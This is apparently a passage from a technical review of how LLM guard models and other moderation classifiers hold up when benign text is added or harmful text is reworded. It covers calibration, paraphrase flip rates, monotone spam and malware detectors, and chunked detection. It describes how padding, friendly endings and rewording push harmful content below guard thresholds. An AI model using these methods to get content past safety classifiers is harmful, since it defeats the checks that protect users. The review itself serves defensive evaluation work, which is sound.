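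The disagreement about relevance may have a similar cause. Chen et al. found that filler on the same topic as the passage gave slightly higher recall than random filler, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on length. She et al. found that relevant passages mostly caused more flips. If related text makes a guard more likely to output "unsafe", the guard will catch more harmful passages and flip more labels from "safe" to "unsafe".

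Together, the two studies suggest that a small amount of surrounding text can change labels in either direction, and that much larger amounts push most guards towards "safe". The exceptions matter when choosing a guard. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B, for example, lost only 5 points of recall up to 16,384 words.

### Does neutral text leave the label unchanged?

Chen and colleagues gave every long text in their benchmark the label of the passage inside it. The harmful prompts in one of their source collections average 11 words. A prompt of that length is about 0.03% of a 32,768-word text, and they still count a verdict of "safe" as an error.

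That is reasonable for dangerous instructions, but for a rude remark it depends on whether the operator wants to judge the whole text or its worst part. The surrounding text can also change how a request reads. "Tell me how to do this" is addressed to the chatbot when it stands alone, but between two articles about medieval history it may look like a quotation. The researchers also checked each piece of filler on its own, so they would have missed any that made a harmless question worrying.

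*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a more careful approach. Its developers built long texts by inserting malicious content into benign documents, then labelled each finished text for safety instead of reusing the inserted passage's label. This is slow for people, who would need more than two hours to read a single text of 32,768 words at 240 words a minute. Labelling a random sample at each length would take less time, and separate results for insults, requests and instructions would show where the passage's original label can be trusted.

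## Calibration and stability under rewording

Calibration compares the scores of groups of texts with how often those texts carry the harmful label. It doesn't measure how a single text's score changes when the writer rewords the text, so calibration and stability need separate tests.

### Measuring calibration

Most studies of guard models work with confidence, which is the probability of whichever label the classifier chooses. A moderation score of 0.2 means the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.8. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort *N* test texts into groups with similar confidence. They then compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy, the share of its labels that are right:

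ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of texts in group *m*, and the sum runs over all groups. An invented classifier tested on 1,000 texts might give these results:

| Texts in group | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of texts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

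The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.078. This classifier is overconfident in the first two groups and underconfident in the third, but the formula doesn't account for the direction of the error.

The result also depends on which texts are in the test set. Suppose a classifier scores 100 texts at 0.7 and 70 of them are harmful, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If the test set keeps only those 70, accuracy is 100% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 30 percentage points, although the classifier is the same. On a set of only harmful texts, a classifier that called every text harmful with complete certainty would have an ECE of zero.

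### Perfect calibration without stability

On a hypothetical site with 1,000 comments, half have a friendly ending. Of those, 20% are harmful, compared with 80% of the rest. A classifier scores comments only by their ending, giving 0.2 if it is friendly and 0.8 if it isn't. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but adding a friendly ending to a harmful comment cuts its score from 0.8 to 0.2, and at a threshold of 0.5 the comment is no longer flagged.

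The classifier stays calibrated only as long as people's writing habits don't change. If the writers of the 400 harmful comments without a friendly ending all added one, 900 comments would have friendly endings, and 500 of those would be harmful. The classifier would still score all 900 at 0.2, and it would score the other 100, all harmless, at 0.8. It would be right about 400 of the 1,000 comments, with 0.8 confidence in each, so its ECE would rise to 0.40.

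Stability doesn't guarantee calibration. A classifier that gives every text a score of 0.9 is stable under rewording, but its scores are far too high for a site where most comments are harmless.

### What recalibration can change

Developers can adjust the scores of a finished classifier with a formula fitted to labelled texts. A common choice is temperature scaling. A guard model's score comes from the margin *m* between its logits for "unsafe" and "safe", and temperature scaling divides every margin by the same positive number *T*:

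score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* / *T*))

The developer chooses the *T* that minimises the average logarithmic penalty on the labelled texts. A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a *T* below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. With *T* = 3, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.27.

Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, replaces the scores with the non-decreasing set of values that best fits the labels. Suppose four equally large groups of texts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and 10%, 40%, 30% and 90% of the texts in them, respectively, are harmful. The middle two percentages are in the wrong order, so the method averages them and returns 0.10, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.90. Texts that scored 0.6 now score 0.35, so they would no longer be flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

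With two classes and a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling can't change any label. A score is at least 0.5 exactly when *m* is zero or more, and dividing *m* by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign. At a threshold of 0.9, the text whose score went from 0.95 to 0.73 would lose its flag unless the operator also adjusted the threshold.

Neither method can correct a wrong ordering, because both apply a non-decreasing function *f* to the scores. If *a* < *b*, then *f*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*b*). When a remark about trains lowers an insult's score from 0.80 to 0.55, recalibration can at best make the two scores equal, and only by giving the same value to every score in between, which erases real differences among other texts. Recalibration also would not change the classifier that scores texts only by their endings, because that classifier is already calibrated.

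However, temperature scaling can make scores look steadier. With *T* = 3, the insult's two scores become 0.61 and 0.52, so the drop shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10. Differences between unrelated texts in the same range also shrink, so the classifier is no better at telling an insult from a harmless comment. Near the ends of the scale, the effect can reverse. Scores of 0.98 and 0.90 become 0.79 and 0.68, so the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.11.

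### Guard models in 2024

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve datasets. Six of the guards could judge users' prompts, and all nine could judge chatbots' responses. These are their average ECEs in per cent, over seven sets of prompts and four sets of responses:

| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
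|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | 17.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.8 |

All of these averages are above 10%, which the researchers regard as poor. On one set of prompts, several guards, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, made most of their predictions with at least 90% confidence. The prompt averages need some caution because two of the seven sets contain only harmful prompts. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset to 68.1% on one of the harmful-only sets.

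The twelfth dataset consisted of disguised harmful prompts and the responses to them. The average ECE was 54.0% for prompts and 20.3% for responses. The researchers also split the responses by the chatbot that wrote them. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar, but these groups had only 69 and 45 responses, and small samples tend to inflate ECE.

Recalibration had mixed results. The researchers fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it everywhere. The average ECE on prompts fell by at most 2.2 percentage points, and MD-Judge's ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. For three of the guards, they also fitted a temperature on 100 examples from the same collection as one of the test sets. This lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE on that set's prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, while the XSTest temperature lowered it only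 to 20.4%. That difference would be expected if a correction has to match the texts it is used on.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It divides a guard's probabilities by the ones the guard gives to a blank input, then rescales them to sum to one. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200 and turns a score of 0.01 into 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell to between 0.1% and 0.2% on the two all-harmful sets, probably only because it was now flagging almost everything. On OpenAI's dataset, where most prompts are safe, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

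The same experiments give limited evidence of instability. Replacing the blank prompt with the single word "unsafe" lowered Llama Guard's probability of "safe" from 75.5% to 18.2%, but WildGuard's only from 99.5% to 92.0%. A lone word isn't a request, so Llama Guard was reacting strongly to vocabulary.

### Later measurements

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with four guard models on about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks. Half of the texts were harmful. The guard comparison left out one benchmark, on everyday morality. On the other six, expected calibration error was 7.6% for an Aegis guard, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma, and averaged 20.5% for the general-purpose models. Aegis and WildGuard had some advantage because each had training data that overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

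Temperature scaling worked much better here than it had in 2024, cutting the general-purpose models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, probably because Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled texts and tested it on the other half, so both had the same mix. The correction didn't make the models good moderators. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 36.8% to 11.8%, but it still wrongly flagged 85% of harmless texts. Before any correction, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of harmful texts. Outsiders can't run this test on every newer model. Without access to GPT-5.4 mini's token probabilities, Hu could record its labels and the confidence it stated in words, but couldn't calculate an ECE to compare with the others.

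The other recent comparison, *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 guards on seven datasets. Its own guard, which scores a text by whether "safe" or "unsafe" better explains its words, had the lowest average ECE at 8.8%. Llama Guard 3 had 9.5%, WildGuard 10.9%, Llama Guard 4 12.7% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%.

These numbers look better than the ones from 2024, but the improvement isn't due to newer guards. The two studies have two guards and five named datasets in common, and the later study reports a lower ECE every time:

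| Dataset | Llama Guard 3, Liu and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, Lek and colleagues | WildGuard, Liu and colleagues | WildGuard, Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| XSTest | 13.9% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% | 23.2% | 12.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 25.3% | 7.4% | 23.3% | 6.0% |

The teams sampled SafeRLHF differently, which may explain some of the gap in the last row. The gaps in the other rows could come from the instructions given to the guards, the way long texts were cut, or the grouping used to calculate ECE. A guard's ECE isn't fixed, so a buyer can't compare an ECE from one paper with an ECE from another.

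Even rankings within one paper can depend on a single dataset. Llama Guard 3 has a lower average ECE than WildGuard in Lek and colleagues' results only because one of the seven datasets consists entirely of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. WildGuard's ECE on that dataset is 23.8%. Without it, WildGuard averages 8.8% and Llama Guard 3 averages 9.8%.

### Rewording the instructions

A general-purpose model used as a moderator reads an instruction as well as a text, and either one can be reworded. Hu reworded the instruction for four models on three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model kept its tendency either to flag too much or to miss too much. But some of the changes were large. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless XSTest prompts under the original instruction and 49% under the new one.

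Hu also swapped the letters (A) and (B) that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On the morality benchmark, the share of harmless texts that OLMo wrongly flagged rose from 3% to 73%, and the share of harmful texts it missed fell from 80% to 2%. The texts were identical, so nearly all of that change came from the swap.

### Rewording the text

Pinneri and Louizos, of Qualcomm AI Research, kept the instructions fixed and reworded chatbots' responses. They tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrased each response several times, then checked which paraphrases kept its meaning.

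Their scores are reversed from those in the rest of this section, so 0 means unsafe and 1 means safe. They divided the responses into three groups by original score and calculated the share of responses in each group with at least one paraphrase that scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

| Guard model | Original score 0.75–1 (safe) | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Original score 0–0.25 (unsafe) |
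|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.80% | 76.92% | 75.00% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83.33% | 50.00% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.49% | 51.35% | 53.12% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50.00% | 38.90% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.77% | 48.58% | 35.71% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.06% | 23.55% | 60.00% |

Rewording almost never changed a confident "safe" rating but often changed a confident "unsafe" one. It's hard to say how often, because the paper doesn't report how many responses were in each group. The percentages do imply minimum group sizes. A rate of 75.00% could be three responses out of four, and 60.00% could be three out of five, but ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% requires at least 32 responses and Granite's 0.06% at least 1,539. The real groups may be larger, but if Granite's 60% was three out of five, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

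If the guards call nearly everything safe, some of the few responses they call unsafe are probably flukes, which a paraphrase would tend to undo. Llama Guard 3 scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. A reader without the conversation would probably find both harmless, and if so, the flip from unsafe to safe corrected an error.

Some paraphrases also changed the tone or meaning. Llama Guard 3 gave a safety score of 0.50 to a stiff sentence saying that some people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions", and 0.02 to "They should go back to their own country." The second is a familiar taunt, so a lower score is reasonable. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, human raters judged only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted to be close matches in meaning. Keeping only the pairs it accepted with at least 95% confidence raised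 this to 83%. If each of five paraphrases independently had a 17% chance of being a poor match, about 61% of sets would contain at least one. Most of those sets would not flip, since a poor paraphrase of a harmless response is usually harmless too, but the flip rates can't be treated as pure error rates.

The cleanest evidence comes from two sets of sentences that people wrote and checked. One set contains polite and playful ways to decline a request. Llama Guard 3 8B scored the original refusal at 0.999 on average across many prompts, and "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" at 0.962. But for at least one prompt, the second version scored 0.98 lower. Declining to answer is harmless whatever the question was, so this drop is an error, and it can't be seen in the average.

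### Training for consistency

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all versions of a response similar scores. Their method, which needs no human labels, calculates one target score for each set of paraphrases and penalises the guard for the average distance between its scores and that target.

Using the mean or median as the target tended to push scores towards "safe". With some guards, no response was left in the unsafe group, and accuracy on the BeaverTails benchmark fell. The researchers therefore converted the scores to log-odds and chose the target according to their skew. If a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, the target was the 25th percentile, so the outliers moved down to join the majority. If a few looked much less safe, it was the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric set, it was the 40th, which leans slightly towards "unsafe".

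After this training, the average flip rate across the six guards fell from 36.1% to 14.9%, and accuracy on BeaverTails improved for five of them. Steadier labels weren't necessarily correct, though. ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate fell from 35.0% to 6.5%, but its accuracy was only 49.1%.

Those averages weight the three confidence groups equally, although one group may have had a handful of responses and another had well over a thousand. An appendix splits the responses into two groups, at 0.5. The flip rate fell for all six guards among responses scored unsafe, but it rose for five of the six among responses scored safe. For ShieldGemma 2B, it fell from 63.64% to 33.80% in the unsafe group and rose from 0.84% to 3.56% in the safe group. In a hypothetical set with 50 responses scored unsafe and 2,000 scored safe, both before and after training, about 49 responses would have flipped before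 training and 88 after it. The published rates therefore don't establish that flips became rarer overall.

The researchers also tested styles that were not in the guards' training, including legalese and pirate talk. Flip rates in the unsafe group again fell for all six guards, while in the safe group they rose for three and fell for three.

### Do calibration and consistency go together?

Pinneri and Louizos report that consistency training improves calibration, and that calibrating with temperature scaling reduces flips within confidence groups. For ShieldGemma 9B, temperature scaling cut the flip rate in the middle confidence group from 50% to 3.22%. This reduction seems to conflict with the proof that temperature scaling doesn't change labels.

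This happened because responses changed groups. The fitted temperature was 5, the highest the researchers allowed, which moves every original score between about 0.004 and 0.996 to between 0.25 and 0.75. The middle group therefore includes many responses that the guard had scored as safe with high confidence and that never flipped. For example, adding 300 responses with no flips to a group of 20 with 10 flips lowers the flip rate from 50% to 3.1%, though no labels change. Regrouping can also raise the rates, as it did for both sizes of Granite Guardian. The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix, where the flip rates on each side of 0.5 are identical before and after scaling for every guard. Their main text is therefore misleading when it recommends temperature scaling to improve consistency without retraining.

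The first claim holds for four of the six guards. These are their ECEs on BeaverTails:

| Guard model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 28.3% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 18.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.3% | 42.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 12.7% |

The largest improvement is about 35%, slightly below the 40% claimed in the paper. Calibration got worse for both sizes of Granite Guardian, even though their average flip rates fell.

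Both results may occur because pulling the scores of a set together makes them less extreme, which helps a guard that was overconfident and harms one that wasn't. The fitted temperatures support this explanation. Before training, both Llama Guards needed a temperature of 5.0 to correct their overconfidence, compared with 2.8 and 3.2 afterwards. Granite's temperatures started near 1 and fell to 0.75 and 0.57, which means training left it underconfident. Higher accuracy may also have contributed to the Llama Guards' improvement.

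Comparing guards doesn't reveal a general link between calibration and stability either. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and an unsafe prompt, and asked the guards to judge only the response. With the unsafe prompts, the share of responses labelled unsafe was 31 percentage points higher for WildGuard and 42 points higher for Qwen3Guard. ShieldGemma's labels didn't change, although all three of its sizes had a higher average ECE than WildGuard. This is probably because ShieldGemma uses a separate template for judging responses.

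## Classifiers whose scores cannot fall when text is added

Consistency training makes a guard model's scores steadier on average, but it does not guarantee a steady score for any particular text. A developer can, however, build a classifier whose score is guaranteed not to fall when any text is added, a property called additive monotonicity. Most of the research on this comes from spam filtering and malware detection, where attackers have long added harmless material to harmful messages and programs.

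### How pooling lets benign text cancel harm

Many classifiers compute a value for each part of a text and then pool the values into one, *z*, which they convert to a score. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful phrase a value of +3 and each of eight benign sentences −0.5, and converts *z* to a score with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). If it pools by taking the sum, *z* is 3 − 8 × 0.5 = −1 and the score is 0.27. If it takes the mean, *z* is −1 / 9, or about −0.11, and the score is 0.47. If it takes the maximum, *z* is still 3 and the score is 0.95, the same as for the phrase alone.

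| Benign sentences added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a sum | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Score with a mean | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Score with a maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a sum, benign sentences cancel the harmful phrase, and enough of them can push the score arbitrarily close to zero. With a mean, they dilute the phrase, so one benign sentence lowers the score more than it would with a sum, but the score can't drop below 0.38, the score of a benign sentence alone. If the benign sentences had a value of exactly 0, the score would stay at 0.95 with a sum but still fall to 0.58 with a mean. Attention in a language model behaves more like the mean because its weights always add up to one.

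If a classifier sums the values of a text's parts and none can be negative, adding text never lowers the score. But small positive values accumulate. Thirty harmless sentences with a value of +0.1 each add up to +3, the same value as the harmful phrase, whereas taking their maximum would give only 0.1.

Developers often use a sum without choosing to. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that linear classifiers and simple neural networks compute one whenever their input is a list of the features present. Each feature has its own column of learned weights, and the first layer adds up the columns for the listed features.

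### From spam filters to non-negative weights

In 2005, Lowd and Meek showed that adding words common in ordinary email could get spam past a filter. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018), Lowd and Meek thought the only effective answer was to retrain the filter periodically. Fleshman and colleagues tried to remove the weakness instead.

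Fleshman and colleagues' spam filter adds up a weight for each word in a message, plus a constant, and blocks the message if the total is zero or more. Ordinary training gives negative weights to words typical of legitimate email. They required every weight to be zero or higher, so adding a word cannot lower the total. The constant then has to be negative, or the filter would block everything. Legitimate email still affects the training because it helps determine the constant, which sets the total word weight needed to block a message.

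They tested the filter on two public email collections. Adding seven words to each spam message in one collection, and four in the other, got all of the spam past an ordinary filter. Adding words can't get spam past the constrained filter, but it was less accurate on unaltered email, at 82.6% compared with 96.5% in one collection and 93.6% compared with 99.7% in the other. In the first collection, it missed 18% of spam, while the ordinary filter missed 0.7%. The published precision and recall also imply that it blocked about three times as many legitimate messages.

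The same constraint worked less perfectly on MalConv, a neural network that looks for malware in the raw bytes of Windows programs. After content was added to 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% evaded the ordinary version and 0.6% evaded the constrained one, when the expected figure was zero. Fleshman and colleagues traced the exceptions to padding. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special value, which slightly raised the malware score. Longer files need less padding, so adding content removed some of that increase. A limit on input length, such as Perspective's, can break the guarantee for text in a similar way.

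Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, first asked which features of a program an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. Anyone can make a program import a library it doesn't use, but removing one it needs may break it. The researchers dropped features that were easy to change in both directions, which left 8 of 13 categories. They then trained decision trees whose combined output could only move towards "malware" as the remaining features were added.

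This classifier detected 62% of malware with a false alarm rate of 1%. The researchers report a loss of about 13% compared with a regular classifier that used all the features. The regular classifier would have detected about 75% if they mean percentage points, or 71% if they mean a relative drop. The monotone classifier also lacked five categories of features, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the monotone constraint alone.

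### Does a robust classifier have to be monotone?

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, connect robustness and monotonicity mathematically. They begin with a set of changes that an attacker can make. If those changes can turn program *P* into program *P*′, they write *P* ≤ *P*′. With *f* for the score and *τ* for the threshold, a detector is robust if, whenever *P* ≤ *P*′,

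*f*(*P*) ≥ *τ* implies *f*(*P*′) ≥ *τ*.

In other words, no permitted change removes a flag. Their first proposition is that a detector is robust if permitted changes never lower any feature and raising a feature never lowers the score. The first condition rules out some obvious features. For example, a writer who can only add text can't lower the number of insults in a comment, but can lower the percentage of words that are insults. Gimenez and colleagues make the same point about features that record the proportions of different bytes in a file.

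They also argue the converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. This is true of flags but not of scores. Suppose adding text lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50. The text is still flagged, so the detector is robust by their definition, but the proof assumes that robustness rules out such a fall. The proof works if *f* is a yes-or-no decision, or if the detector is robust at every possible threshold. Herzog and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that a robust detector's score can never decrease.

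Neither proposition guarantees that an accurate, robust detector exists for a given task. Both apply only to the changes in the attacker's set, so a proof about additions does not cover deletions or paraphrases.

### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues built MalSets, a monotone detector for Android apps. Its input is the set of text strings that software extracts from an app, such as the permissions the app requests and the functions it calls. A general-purpose text encoder and a small neural network turn each string into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value across all the strings, then calculates a weighted sum of those maximums with no negative weights.

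With two positions instead of 200, a malicious string might have the values (4, 1) and a benign one (0, 2). Together they give (4, 2). Adding the benign string can't lower either of the malicious string's values, so it can't lower the score if the weights are non-negative.

The guarantee depends on the final weights being non-negative. If the weight on the second position were negative, the rise from 1 to 2 would lower the score. Herzog and colleagues tested a version that allowed negative weights, and the strongest of their five attacks, which had full knowledge of the model, evaded it 96.5% of the time. A version that added up non-negative values instead of taking maximums was never evaded, although it was slightly less accurate. Taking maximums mainly limits accumulation and isn't needed for the guarantee.

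The researchers used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, then updated it with 400 newly labelled apps a month and tested it on the 30 months from July 2022. The table gives F1 in per cent, without attacks and with every malicious app modified. In the attacked condition, the apps labelled for the monthly updates could include modified ones. The last column comes from a separate test in which modified apps never entered training.

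| Detector | F1, no attack | F1, attacked | Evasion without retraining on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 0% |
| Same design, negative weights allowed | 48.1 | 36.7 | 96.5% |
| DRMD, a neural detector | 43.6 | 32.3 | 100% |
| TIF, a neural detector | 39.6 | 1.9 | 100% |
| MonoGBT, monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0% |

The abstract's claim of "state-of-the-art performance" for MalSets holds for F1 under attack but not on unmodified apps, where MalSets scores below DRMD, TIF and its own unconstrained version. Its F1 there is 20% lower than the unconstrained version's, a smaller loss than earlier monotone detectors had. The corresponding loss for MonoGBT was 37%.

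Some of that loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature of a malicious one and a few more, a monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high. The researchers found that this problem affects 32% of malware when a detector uses only 10,000 selected features, and 3% when it uses every string.

### What carries over to language

Under additive monotonicity, a newspaper report that quotes a threat in full must score at least as high as the threat alone, however clearly the journalist condemns it. In malware detection, this kind of overlap between harmful and harmless examples is largely a sign that the detector needs more features, but in language it is part of how people quote, deny and explain.

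Word order causes a further problem. App features form an unordered set, and MalSets computes each string's values without looking at the others. A classifier that treated a comment as a set of words in the same way would have to score "You are not an idiot" at least as high as "You are an idiot", because the first sentence contains every word of the second plus "not". Language models avoid this because words affect how they process other words, but this also means that an added word can lower the score.

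A compromise is to divide the text into passages, score each one separately with an ordinary classifier, and report the highest score. The classifier can then handle negation within a passage. Adding a new passage can't lower the highest score if the original passages stay unchanged. Inserting "not" into a passage changes it, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the score can fall, which is desirable in this case.

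The guarantee can also fail by accident. Suppose software cuts a text into pieces of 64 words, and someone adds a greeting at the start. Every later boundary moves, and a harmful passage that used to fit in one piece may now be split between two. If all alignments are equally likely, the probability that a boundary splits a 40-word passage is 39/64, or 61%. With 256-word pieces, the probability is 15%. Dividing the text at sentence boundaries avoids the problem when people add only whole sentences, but it also separates sentences that make sense only together.

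Program logs are more like text than app features are, because their lines come in order. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes classifiers for these logs in which a new line can raise the probability of malware but never lower it. Checking a chatbot's answer as it appears is a similar task for a guard model, since the earlier words stay in place. But later words in an answer can show that earlier ones were a quotation, which doesn't happen in a program log.

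### Chunked detection

The nearest tested counterpart for text is chunked detection, one of LongGuard's remedies for dilution. Chen and colleagues cut a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words and ran the guard model on each piece separately. They labelled the whole text unsafe if the model labelled any piece unsafe, which amounts to taking the maximum over the labels.

In the full version, the guard first classifies the whole text, and an "unsafe" verdict is final. Otherwise, the software chooses a piece size based on the text's length and whether it is a prompt or a response, though in some cases it doesn't split the text. Adding text can therefore change the size of the pieces and where they begin, so the method doesn't guarantee that a text judged "unsafe" will still be judged "unsafe" after the addition.

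Chunking still recovered much of the performance the guards had lost. Averaged over six guards, F1 for unsafe text rose from 64.9% to 82.0% on the main benchmark. The improvement was largest for long texts. Between 256 and 32,768 words, F1 fell from 82.7% to 40.2% without chunking, but only from 85.0% to 79.4% with it. Guards that already handled long texts well gained little. PolyGuard's F1 rose by 2 points, compared with 29 for Nemotron Guard V3. Chunking also raised F1 by 24 points when the filler was conversation, 12 when it was code and 17 when it was Chinese text.

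The main drawback was an increase in false alarms, from 16.9% to 29.4% of safe texts. On two other sets, made by lengthening chatbot responses, F1 rose by more than 20 points, while false alarms rose by 5 points on one and fell by 1 point on the other. The guards also had to process 1.44 times the original amount of text at 256 words and 2.94 times at 32,768 words.

### More passages, more false alarms

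Each added passage gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages, and its errors are independent. The chance that it flags none of 50 harmless passages is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so it wrongly flags 39.5% of harmless texts of that length. To reduce this to 1%, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.02% per passage. Operators usually lower the rate by raising the threshold, which makes the classifier miss more harmful passages.

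Chen and colleagues measured how this works out in practice. These are the average false alarm rates of the six guards when every text was cut into 64-word pieces:

| Pieces | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe texts wrongly flagged | 21.8% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 64.2% | 75.5% |

Some pieces must be much more likely than others to cause a false alarm. If every piece had the same independent chance, a rate of 0.27% would account for the 75.5% in the last column, but it would produce false alarms in only about 1% of four-piece texts, far below the 21.8% in the table. Some of the benchmark passages are harmless requests that sound dangerous, and these probably cause most of the false alarms in short texts. The screened filler should be less likely to cause them than ordinary prose.

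The independence assumption can overstate the false alarm rate for whole texts. If a classifier reacts to a word that appears throughout an article, its errors will occur together in that article rather than across many. In the extreme case, where all 50 passages trigger a false alarm together or not at all, the rate for whole texts stays at 1%. An operator can measure the real rate by running the classifier on complete harmless texts of the lengths the service receives.

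Taking the highest passage score also discards surrounding context that makes a passage less serious, such as an explanation in the next sentence or a fictional frame three pages earlier. Longer passages preserve more context, but they leave more room for harmless text to dilute the score.

Taking the maximum over passages may miss harm that is spread across several of them. Suppose a stranger makes three veiled remarks, each with a value of +1. The maximum is 1, which gives a score of 0.73, while the sum is 3, which gives 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, only the sum catches the pattern. If values can't be negative, adding text never lowers the sum, but a long harmless text could also reach the threshold. An operator could instead score each passage and the whole text, and keep the highest score. This can catch a pattern that no single passage shows, though adding harmless text can still lower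 the whole-text score.

### Adversarial training

Developers who don't want to restrict a classifier's design can train it on edited examples instead. In adversarial training, they search for the edits that most mislead the current classifier, give the edited examples their original labels, and train on them. Wang and colleagues did a simple version of this for MTTM when they retrained a moderation model on 300 altered toxic messages. The method lets the classifier treat any word as harmless, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier will withstand edits the search didn't find.

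Adversarial training can also make a classifier flag harmless content. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) cites two earlier attempts that raised false alarm rates to 67% and 85%. If a developer adds unlimited benign content to malicious files and still labels them malicious, they come to resemble harmless files, and the classifier learns to flag both. A moderation model trained on threats buried in thousands of words of ordinary prose could start flagging ordinary prose for the same reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues limited how much each edit could change, and their adversarially trained models had false alarm rates of 0.15% or less.

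Verified training lies between adversarial training and a monotone design. It calculates an upper limit on the classifier's error over every edit in a defined set, whereas adversarial training searches for individual bad edits. The best-balanced PDF model had a false alarm rate of 0.56%, compared with 0.07% after ordinary training, and the researchers could prove that an average of 92.27% of malicious test files would keep their label across three kinds of edit. When the permitted edits included unlimited additions, false alarms rose to 1.93%, about the same as for monotone decision trees on these files. The calculation was feasible because each file was represented as a list of 3,514 features, each present or absent. A developer couldn't check harmless sentences this way because they don't form such a list.

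The MalSets experiments directly compare a guarantee with retraining. When attacked apps could enter the monthly updates, the strongest attack's success rate against the unconstrained version fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and that version's F1 was within 2 points of MalSets's. The F1 gap widened to 8 points against attackers who kept modifying each app until the detector was confident enough not to select it for labelling. Without any attack, the unconstrained version was ahead by almost 10 points. A service that rarely sees deliberate padding would therefore lose accuracy by choosing the guarantee, which would make sense only if it needed a score that provably never falls for some other reason.

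## Using the scores to measure harm

Researchers who use moderation scores to measure harm average them to find out whether a forum has become more abusive, or whether one chatbot insults people more than another. Nobody reads most of the texts, so errors in the scores go into the average uncorrected.

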